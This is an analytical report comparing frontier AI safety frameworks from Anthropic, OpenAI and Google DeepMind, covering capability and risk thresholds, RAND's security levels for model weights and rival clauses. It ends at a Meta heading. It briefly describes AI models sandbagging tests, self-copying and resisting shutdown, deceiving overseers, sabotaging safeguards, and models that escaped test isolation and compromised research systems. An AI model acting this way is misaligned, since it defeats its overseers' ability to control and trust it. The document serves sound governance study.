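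Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 safeguards when a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without help, because it now thought them unnecessary for these abilities at the levels it had first described. It replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. If a model could carry out a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, the company would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had included the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats.

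#### Longer intervals and a new burden of proof

Anthropic kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as one reason to run full tests, but extended the time limit from three months to six for testing models that had improved through fine-tuning and other techniques. Under the shorter limit, its teams had to test so often that the quality of the tests suffered. The longer limit gives a model more time to gain abilities that nobody has checked for. Anthropic tried to allow for this by requiring that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold even with the improvements the company expected after the tests.

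The 2023 policy relied on tests with pass marks set in advance. A model that passed two of the five self-copying tasks, for instance, was below the warning line. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, and the argument had four parts:

- The company had identified the likeliest and most serious ways of using the model to cause harm, and had left out none that carried substantial risk.
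- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and the results did not come from a fault in the tests.
- Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful help from the model, even without its safety training.
- The company had made informal forecasts of whether more training or better techniques would improve the results before the next full round of tests.

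Under this rule, which was behind precautionary activation, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards unless there was a convincing case that they were unnecessary. Under the 2023 policy, a model that narrowly failed the tests could have avoided them. Anthropic said it made the change because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The disadvantage is that an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a score against a published pass mark, and Anthropic both wrote the argument and judged it. The company promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

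Anthropic also made its safeguard requirements less specific. Its 2023 policy had listed particular measures, while the 2024 update mostly described the result they had to achieve, such as making it highly unlikely that attackers could consistently get dangerous help. This brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that its first year under the policy had taught it to build more flexibility into its policies and track its compliance better.

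#### When the safeguards are late

If Anthropic could not put the full ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, Version 2.0 allowed faster or simpler interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If these were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, for security failures, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was ready. Training could then continue even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

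A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The 2023 emergency clause had given a rogue state as its example, but the footnote could apply to any rival company, much as Campos had warned.

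### Limits on ability and limits on risk

Anthropic intended its safeguards to keep risk at "acceptable levels". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, June 2024) examined how to define such a level. It distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might set a risk threshold under which a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

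Campos had cited a limit of this kind for US nuclear reactors. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000, and consider an annual risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

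The risk from a model depends not only on its abilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, whether they can get access and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues observed that AI companies mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They thought this could make thresholds too strict, though it can also make them too lenient.

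#### A worked example

Suppose a company forbids the release of any model that scores 70 or more on a test of biology skills. It has two models, and all the numbers here are invented. If people would have made the same number of attacks anyway, the harm that a model adds is

extra deaths per year = (attempts per year that use the model) × (increase in each attempt's chance of success) × (deaths per successful attack).

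This simplifies Anterola and colleagues' formula, in which AI can also change the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 65 | 80 |
| Access | Anyone can download the weights | A few vetted laboratories |
| Attempts per year that use the model | 2 | 0.002, or one in 500 years |
| Increase in chance of success | 0.5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
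| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra deaths per year, on average | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose society would accept an average of one extra death per year. The cut-off at 70 permits A, which carries ten times the acceptable risk, and forbids B, which carries a tenth of it. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because B is the more capable model and any cut-off low enough to stop A also stops B.

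Actual frameworks are less crude, since a company may release a model above the threshold if it has adequate safeguards, and restricted access could be one of them. B could then be released. But A is below the threshold, so the requirement for safeguards doesn't apply to it.

The company could replace its cut-off with a limit on risk, but it would have to know how many people will try to use each model in an attack. If attackers try to use A only once in ten years, its average falls to 0.5 deaths per year and A is acceptable. If attackers get hold of B once in 20 years, its average rises to 2.5 and B is unacceptable. Nobody has good enough data to rule out either possibility. The main reason to base decisions on the test scores is that they stay at 65 and 80 whatever the company assumes about attackers.

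#### Using risk to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues considered poor estimates the main objection to risk thresholds. AI has caused few accidents from which to calculate risk, and the relevant knowledge is divided, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose low figures. But a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also gives different dangers a common unit, so a company can avoid unintentionally being much stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

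They therefore recommended that companies define an acceptable risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. In the example, suppose the company plans a public release and expects two attempts per year. To stay within one extra death per year, the model may raise the chance of success by at most

1 ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points.

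The company then has to find the test score at which a model gives that much help. In the invented case earlier, Alder's trial with 40 volunteers could not distinguish a gain of 45 points from a loss of 15. Measuring a difference of 0.05 points this way would take millions of volunteers. The company can use the calculation as a guide to how cautious to be, but would still have to choose the score by judgement.

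Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also hard. Koessler and colleagues cited a survey in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They argued that regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide this, though companies could start experimenting.

Later attempts to quantify the risk have made more progress on cyberattacks than on biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion per year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but they had to assume most of the other figures, including how much restricted access reduces the harm. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. Risk thresholds are therefore hardest to apply to rare catastrophes, the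 main concern of these frameworks.

Capability thresholds have not become precise either. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) objected that thresholds often omit the circumstances in which harm would occur, which makes it difficult to justify a particular level of safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reviewers gave OpenAI's framework 10 percent on the criterion of stating risk tolerance partly in probabilities, because it contained no probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) similarly criticized phrases such as "meaningful uplift" as too vague to enforce consistently.

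*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that risk thresholds should lead several evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict on a model. Capability thresholds should meet this standard more easily, since evaluators can repeat a capability test but can only guess at the number of attackers. But if a company says only that a model must not "significantly" help a non-expert, and doesn't publish the test or the pass mark, evaluators can also disagree about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

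## Security requirements for model weights since 2024

The frameworks set separate conditions for security, which apply whether or not the company ever releases the model. They do so because a company that finds a flaw in a released model's safeguards can repair the filter, ban the account or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things to a stolen copy running on the thief's computers. If the thief posts the files online, nobody can recall them.

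In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) studied how companies could prevent the theft of model weights. By RAND's count, a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. A thief also avoids nearly all of the expense, because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per 750 words.

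Model weights are easier to guard than some of a company's other secrets, such as a model's design, which an engineer can memorize. Weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and most people who work with a model never need to read them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people: twelve security experts from government and industry, fourteen senior employees of frontier AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access. It then listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and the experts estimated how feasible each was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

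These scores helped determine which security level each measure belonged in. If only the strongest states could carry out an attack, the defence against it went into the highest level. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for the stronger ones, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

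| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on personal devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
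| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; isolated storage |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND's SL4 and SL5 both cover attacks by states, but they differ in how much the state wants the weights. SL4 should stop the kinds of operations that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations those states care about most. RAND also required more independent layers of defence at the higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

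Some attacks may succeed even when a company meets a security level. In a hypothetical case where a company stops 99 percent of attempts by a certain class of attacker, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed about what was possible at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Most state operations never become public, so evidence is scarce, and RAND warned that its estimates might therefore understate the threat.

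RAND described its lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, and explicitly not as a compliance standard. A company can complete most of a list and still leave its weights easy to steal if, for example, it has forgotten a second, poorly guarded copy. A framework's reference to "SL4" therefore defines the attackers a company should be able to resist more clearly than it defines a test the company has to pass.

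### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, tied security to four thresholds. Two required ASL-3 security: the 2024 threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons, and a newer one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic.

Under its two higher thresholds, Anthropic expected models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme to need ASL-4 security, and required at least ASL-4 for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. The ASL-4 standard would protect against states, but the company had not yet written it.

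Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to protect the weights against criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with general techniques. It did not have to stop attacks by states that specifically targeted the company, or by about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not make such attackers much more dangerous. This reasoning is plausible for a state that already has weapons experts, though a state could also publish the stolen weights or lose control of them.

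The company expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees for security and related work. It would minimize access to the weights, check the software and hardware it bought, set traps for intruders, and have independent experts try to break in.

#### The change to the insider rule

Anthropic narrowed the standard on May 14, 2025, shortly before it first used ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

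The policy defined "sophisticated" employees by their access rather than their skill. The group included anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard no longer had to stop these employees, who were best placed to take the weights. It still covered employees with neither kind of access, who would first have to get around the company's controls.

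Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3. For the weapons threshold, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought too few employees were capable of theft to affect the risk much. For the AI research threshold, it was mainly worried that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which requires no theft.

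The first reason is weaker than it looks. Insider theft is less likely when few people have access, but a single employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic cannot undo a leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. The second reason does not account for what a thief could do with the research model, such as use it to build a stronger one, although a model that only matches an entry-level researcher would help less with this.

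The change also put Anthropic's standard below SL3 on insider threats. RAND designed SL3 to deal with disloyal employees as well as criminal groups, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The only reason Anthropic gave for the change was that it had reconsidered the danger. Because it relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason or whether the company was not going to be ready in time.

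### Security requirements at Google and OpenAI

Google's security recommendations use RAND's scale and are stricter for AI research than for biological weapons. Readers can at least see which attackers the company has in mind and disagree with the choice.

OpenAI lists security practices that must all be in place for any model that reaches High capability in biology, cyberattack or AI self-improvement. Staff may have only the access their jobs require, and more than one person must approve changes to critical systems. Security staff must be on call around the clock. The company must also test its defences with simulated attacks and have outside auditors check its controls regularly.

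The security requirements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are mostly general principles of good security. They cover both internal and external adversaries but don't specify how capable an adversary OpenAI expects to stop. Two companies could follow the list while one was ready for a foreign intelligence agency and the other only for ordinary criminals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called this part disappointing. It recommended that OpenAI state which attackers it plans to resist, as Anthropic does, and suggested a stronger principle under which even staff would find it very hard to download the weights.

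OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, describes its security measures more specifically. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access to them, and limits how fast authorised staff can access them. It screens employees and contractors, and restricts outgoing connections by default when it runs a model. But it still does not name a RAND security level or a class of attacker.

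In April 2025, OpenAI had no security standard for Critical models, but it promised to halt development until it had specified one. The company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it added stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption of the weights, when it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack.

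### Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals. For the thresholds where theft matters most, the two differ as follows:

| What the model can do | Security recommended for the industry | The company's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
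| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Roughly SL4, and protection against even the most privileged insiders | Ambitious research projects on security; central logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats |

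In the last two rows, Anthropic promises less than it recommends. It promises a research project, which may not produce a defence, and a log, which can reveal a theft without preventing it. The 2025 policy was firmer. It required security against states for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress, even though Anthropic had not worked out the details. The company now says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

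The recommendation on insiders, by contrast, is now far stricter than the aim Anthropic dropped in 2025 for less capable models. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic wants developers to show that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe much more easily. A company would have to divide up access so that no single person could get around its rules.

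It is doubtful whether SL4 would be enough at this threshold. Anthropic wants a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make any group, including one backed by a top state, significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. But RAND designed SL4 to stop states' standard operations and SL5 to stop their top-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research might well become one of a state's few top priorities. Anthropic does say "roughly" SL4, however, and would adjust the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker.

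#### When a rival need not count as a thief

Anthropic says that if a credible safety regime covers the industry, developers and other actors bound by it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Developers would have to calibrate their security to the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and an effective regulator makes both use strong safeguards and good security. If one stole the other's weights, it would gain a commercial advantage, but it would have to guard and restrict the stolen model as strictly as its own. The theft would be a crime but would add little to the risk of catastrophe, the only risk the recommendation is meant to control.

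The same reasoning could apply to countries. If the most capable states all joined such a regime and kept to it, developers would need to defend only against weaker attackers, and SL4 might be more than they needed. The savings on security could make an international agreement more attractive to everyone. However, a state could join the agreement and steal weights secretly, so the argument depends heavily on whether members' commitments are credible. Companies would also be less protected against a member that later left the regime, because they could not build SL4 or SL5 quickly.

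### Cost and slower research

RAND expected SL4 to require far more sacrifices in productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Its experts disagreed most about measures that would slow work or make collaboration harder. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered such a limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. As a partial solution, RAND suggested letting many researchers use the weights through restricted software that prevents copying.

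The experts also argued about limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and the hardware can send out at most 1 megabyte per second. Copying the weights would then take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit would allow around 170 answers per second, if each answer were 1,000 words, or about 6 kilobytes.

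A popular service might need to send 10,000 answers per second, or 60 megabytes. If all of that traffic passed through one limited connection, an attacker could copy the weights out in a little over nine hours. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why some experts thought limiting bandwidth would be extremely useful and others thought it would either fail or obstruct legitimate use. The limit works best for a model that few people use, such as one still in testing.

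Some strong protections would interfere less with research. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. In mid-2024, RAND thought it was not yet ready for commercial services but that companies could use it in the near future.

### The years needed to build strong security

A company can make a misuse filter more sensitive in an afternoon, but it may need years to redesign a data centre. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It normally advised companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next. But a company that might need several levels within a few years should start early on the measures that take longest.

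The time needed to build SL4 is a problem for any framework in which a threshold triggers stronger security. If a company starts building SL4 only when a model reaches the threshold, it must either stop for a long time or keep the weights under weaker protection. The only way to avoid this is to pay for the security before any test shows that it is necessary. Safety margins of a few months may be long enough to prepare a filter, but they are too short to build SL4.

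RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a type of data centre for running finished models. Companies could build these centres now with proven technology. They would have limited outside connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be poorly suited to a chatbot with millions of users, and even less suited to researchers who change their software every day.

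*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a standard for the highest security level, also starts from the view that AI data centres need their own rules. It calls for rules that developers can update and that limit productivity as little as possible. Builders can use the draft standard for planning, but the data centres still have to be built.

### Rivals with weaker security

Good security at one company achieves less if thieves can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Suppose that company A has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its weights, and company B has a 20 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out is

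1 − (0.98 × 0.80) = 21.6 percent.

If A spends heavily and cuts its risk to 0.2 percent, the total falls only to about 20.2 percent. If B instead matches A's original 2 percent, the total falls to about 4 percent. The percentages are made up, but whenever the models are equally dangerous, most of the benefit comes from improving security at the weakest company. This supports Anthropic's case for industry-wide rules.

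This argument is less persuasive as a reason for company A to do little about security. If A's model is six months ahead, company B has nothing comparable to steal during that time, so A's security determines whether the capability spreads. B may also improve its security later, and if A has waited to see whether it does, A will still need years to catch up.

Protecting the weights also does not protect the know-how used to make them. A later RAND report covers how companies could protect algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training more effective. These are harder to guard because they are spread across many people and documents. RAND defined five levels of protection for them, matching its classes of attacker, and listed 44 ways they could leak. A rival that learned these insights would still need computing power and data to train its own model, so guarding the weights would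 at least delay that rival.

### Evidence of the levels companies have reached

The companies' actual security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also said that AI developers were increasingly moving weights into data centres but sometimes still kept them on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Any company that did so would fall short even of RAND's SL2 benchmark. The speaker did not name the companies, so this is weak evidence about any one of them.

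RAND had a somewhat better impression of current security. Many of the experts it interviewed for its 2024 study believed that organisations already used many of the measures it listed, especially at the lower security levels. In its later work on algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices that the lower levels require. RAND did not claim in either study to have inspected a company and assigned it a level.

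OpenAI has reported that, during tests, its models got past the controls built to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. The company did not describe the incident as a theft of weights. It has since called on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

Audits could provide better evidence, but the frameworks include few commitments to publish it. Under its 2025 standard, Anthropic would plan independent security tests and report the findings to its management. OpenAI promised to summarise audit findings publicly from time to time, but according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it had previously declined to share information about security incidents.

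Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since attackers would also read them. The same post suggested that a company could instead announce that competent testers had tried a certain kind of attack and failed, or state which attacks it believes it can withstand and why.

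## Thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from 2025

OpenAI's list of security practices is part of a complete rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI explained that its models until then had been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cyberattack, even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon, so much of the new version covers how to choose safeguards and judge whether they are good enough. OpenAI still used this version to rate its model Astra in September 2026, although it had announced two weeks earlier that it would revise the framework.

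### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

OpenAI adapted its five tests for tracking a capability partly from a framework that Meta had published shortly before. One test requires the harm to be new, but a harm that experts can already cause still counts as new if a model would make it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for less skilled people. Another requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes problems that build up slowly enough for society to correct them.

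Three areas passed: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these for every release that the framework covers. It put five others into "research categories", where it promises to study the threat and develop tests:

- *Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- *Sandbagging* means performing differently on a safety test than in real use, for instance by deliberately doing badly.
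- *Autonomous replication and adaptation* covers models that can survive, copy themselves and resist shutdown.
- *Undermining safeguards* includes deceiving overseers and planting flaws in safety software.
- *Nuclear and radiological* threats are here because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI can't fully study them outside a classified setting.

OpenAI's research categories have no thresholds that can block a release by themselves. In 2023, self-copying was part of the Critical level for model autonomy, so it could have stopped both release and further development. It is now a research category and can't do so unless OpenAI makes it a tracked category. Some research categories still affect decisions about the tracked ones. For example, if a model sandbags (deliberately underperforms on tests), OpenAI may use a cautiously high estimate of its real ability. If a model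 rated High in biology tends to sabotage its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that those safeguards are adequate despite the sabotage.

### The removal of persuasion and the lower levels

OpenAI also dropped persuasion, one of its four categories in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead handles persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It also said that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but did not specify which of the five it failed.

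*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted this reasoning for moderately persuasive models but not for the strongest ones. Under the 2023 definition, a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. The post argued that society could not cope with such a model, and that a company should track such risks long before they become problems. This seems right for the Critical level, because a policy against political campaigning gives no warning that a model is approaching it. OpenAI later included a risk tier for harmful manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

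OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because it had not used them in running the framework. Fortune (2025) nevertheless contrasted OpenAI's old limit of "medium risk" for releases with its new willingness to consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps.

That comparison makes the change look larger than it was. The 2023 limit applied to the score with safeguards in place, while High now describes what a model can do without them. OpenAI did give up a named maximum for the risk that remains after safeguards. Its safeguards now have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and nobody outside the company can tell in advance how much reduction is sufficient.

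OpenAI abandoned the old score, which it had obtained by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards on. It now called this approach flawed, with good reason, because a model that refuses every question does badly on such a test even if a determined attacker could get past the refusals in an hour.

### High and Critical in biology and cyberattack

OpenAI defines the two levels in these areas as follows:

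| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of tools from 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without people |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a goal alone |

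When a model reaches the High threshold in biology or cyberattack, OpenAI must have its security controls in place and must add safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. For cyberattack, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, because a model that could break out of its sandbox or evade monitoring might leave the company unable to track any other risk. High biology skills do not threaten OpenAI's own computers in this way.

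At the Critical threshold, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The halt has no minimum length, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. It did not write a Critical standard in 2025 because it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High level for cyberattack as vague and objected to its emphasis on automation. A model that lets ten criminals do the work of a hundred, but needs one of them to approve each step, might do as much damage as an automated attacker and still fall below the threshold. The post also described the Critical level as sounding extremely high. Less than a year and a half after writing that definition, OpenAI concluded that Astra met it. The company then released the model on September 3, 2026, according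 to its *Safety overview* (2026), while it was still revising the framework.

### How OpenAI judges its safeguards

OpenAI's staff write two reports for the Safety Advisory Group. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work and the remaining risk.

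OpenAI can make three kinds of argument that it has guarded against misuse: that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. Each plausible known route to severe harm needs at least one of these arguments. OpenAI could therefore let a vetted vaccine laboratory ask questions that it blocks for everyone else, because it trusts the laboratory not to misuse the answers.

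The arguments about misalignment are different. OpenAI might show that the model can't carry out a harmful plan alone, that it reliably acts on good values or follows instructions, that overseers would catch it if it misbehaved, or that its restricted access prevents it from doing damage. Some of these are much harder to establish than others. Testers can check whether a sandbox has internet access, but they have to generalise from the situations they have tested to show that a model acts well in new ones.

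The framework gives examples of evidence for each argument, such as expert attacks on the safeguards and the time taken to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but does not specify what results would be good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* endorses the general direction on misuse but calls the required level of assurance unclear.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The chief executive can reject the group's advice, and only the board can overrule the chief executive.

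### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the other release has changed the risk.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
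- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards can reduce risk only so far once an equally capable model is available without them. Fortune pointed out that the clause applies even to Critical models. Campos had objected to such exceptions in 2023, arguing that every company considers itself one of the good ones. OpenAI's conditions partly address this objection because they depend on a comparison of safeguards, not on the company's good intentions. OpenAI included the last condition specifically to avoid a race to the bottom.

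Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 80 percent. OpenAI could drop to 85 percent and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival had the same clause, it could not cite OpenAI's reduction to justify going below 80 percent, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be more protective. Two companies with this clause therefore can't keep lowering each other's standards. But a newcomer whose safeguards stopped only 50 percent would lower the minimum for both.

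The drop from 99 to 85 percent would also let through 15 times as many attempts. To judge whether that "meaningfully" increases the overall risk, OpenAI would have to estimate how many attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model. It would also need to know how well the rival's safeguards work, and companies publish little about that.

Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about those deployments' safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this step, so the group could find safeguards sufficient partly because competitors' models are already available, without the company announcing any adjustment.

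### Google DeepMind's versions 2.0 to 3.1

Google DeepMind's first framework did not cover models that act against people, but version 2.0, published on February 4, 2025, did. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the company's approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing other aims. Version 3.0, published on September 22, 2025, widened the framework's scope to misaligned models that might interfere with people's control over them. It also extended pre-release reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

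In version 3.0 of its framework, Google was still exploring the misalignment thresholds. It called them "for illustration only" and did not tie them to any rule about which risks it would accept. A model could have reached one without triggering a decision on whether to release it.

#### Harmful manipulation

Version 3.0 also added a threshold for manipulation, a danger that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework five months earlier. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm is reasonably likely to result. The threshold covers large-scale misuse by people, and Google still describes it as exploratory.

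OpenAI and Google started from a similar view, that society can do a lot to protect itself against manipulation. OpenAI concluded that manipulation should be handled outside its framework, while Google kept its threshold and used the argument only to justify less expensive security for the model weights. Because Google still has to test for the ability, it is more likely than OpenAI to notice if the assumption about society's defences stops being true.

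#### The tracked levels of 2026

Google published version 3.1, the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, on April 17, 2026. Its main addition is a set of Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below the Critical Capability Levels and cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind (2025) had already narrowed the critical levels to the threats that need its most rigorous controls. Google accepts the risk of any model below every threshold without further conditions, and before version 3.1 this could have included a model just under a critical level.

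One of Google's two tracked levels covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers "stealth and situational awareness", meaning a model's ability to work out the circumstances it is running in and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this second level if Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google then carries out periodic assessments that include high-risk internal use, and it may require monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

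This replaced the illustrative thresholds of 2025 with one that affects decisions. Google can still accept the risk if it shows that its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second argument is weaker if the model can recognise when it is being tested, which is one of the abilities the threshold describes.

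#### Limited releases and rivals

Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as giving access to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk.

Google considers marginal risk as part of its ordinary assessment of residual risk. Its example is another company's public model that has reached the same threshold but has less effective safeguards. OpenAI similarly requires itself to stay more protective than the rival. But Google doesn't promise to tell the public when a rival's model has affected a decision.

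*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, described the tracked levels as an improvement but criticised the new governance section as thin. It described the framework as still dependent on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

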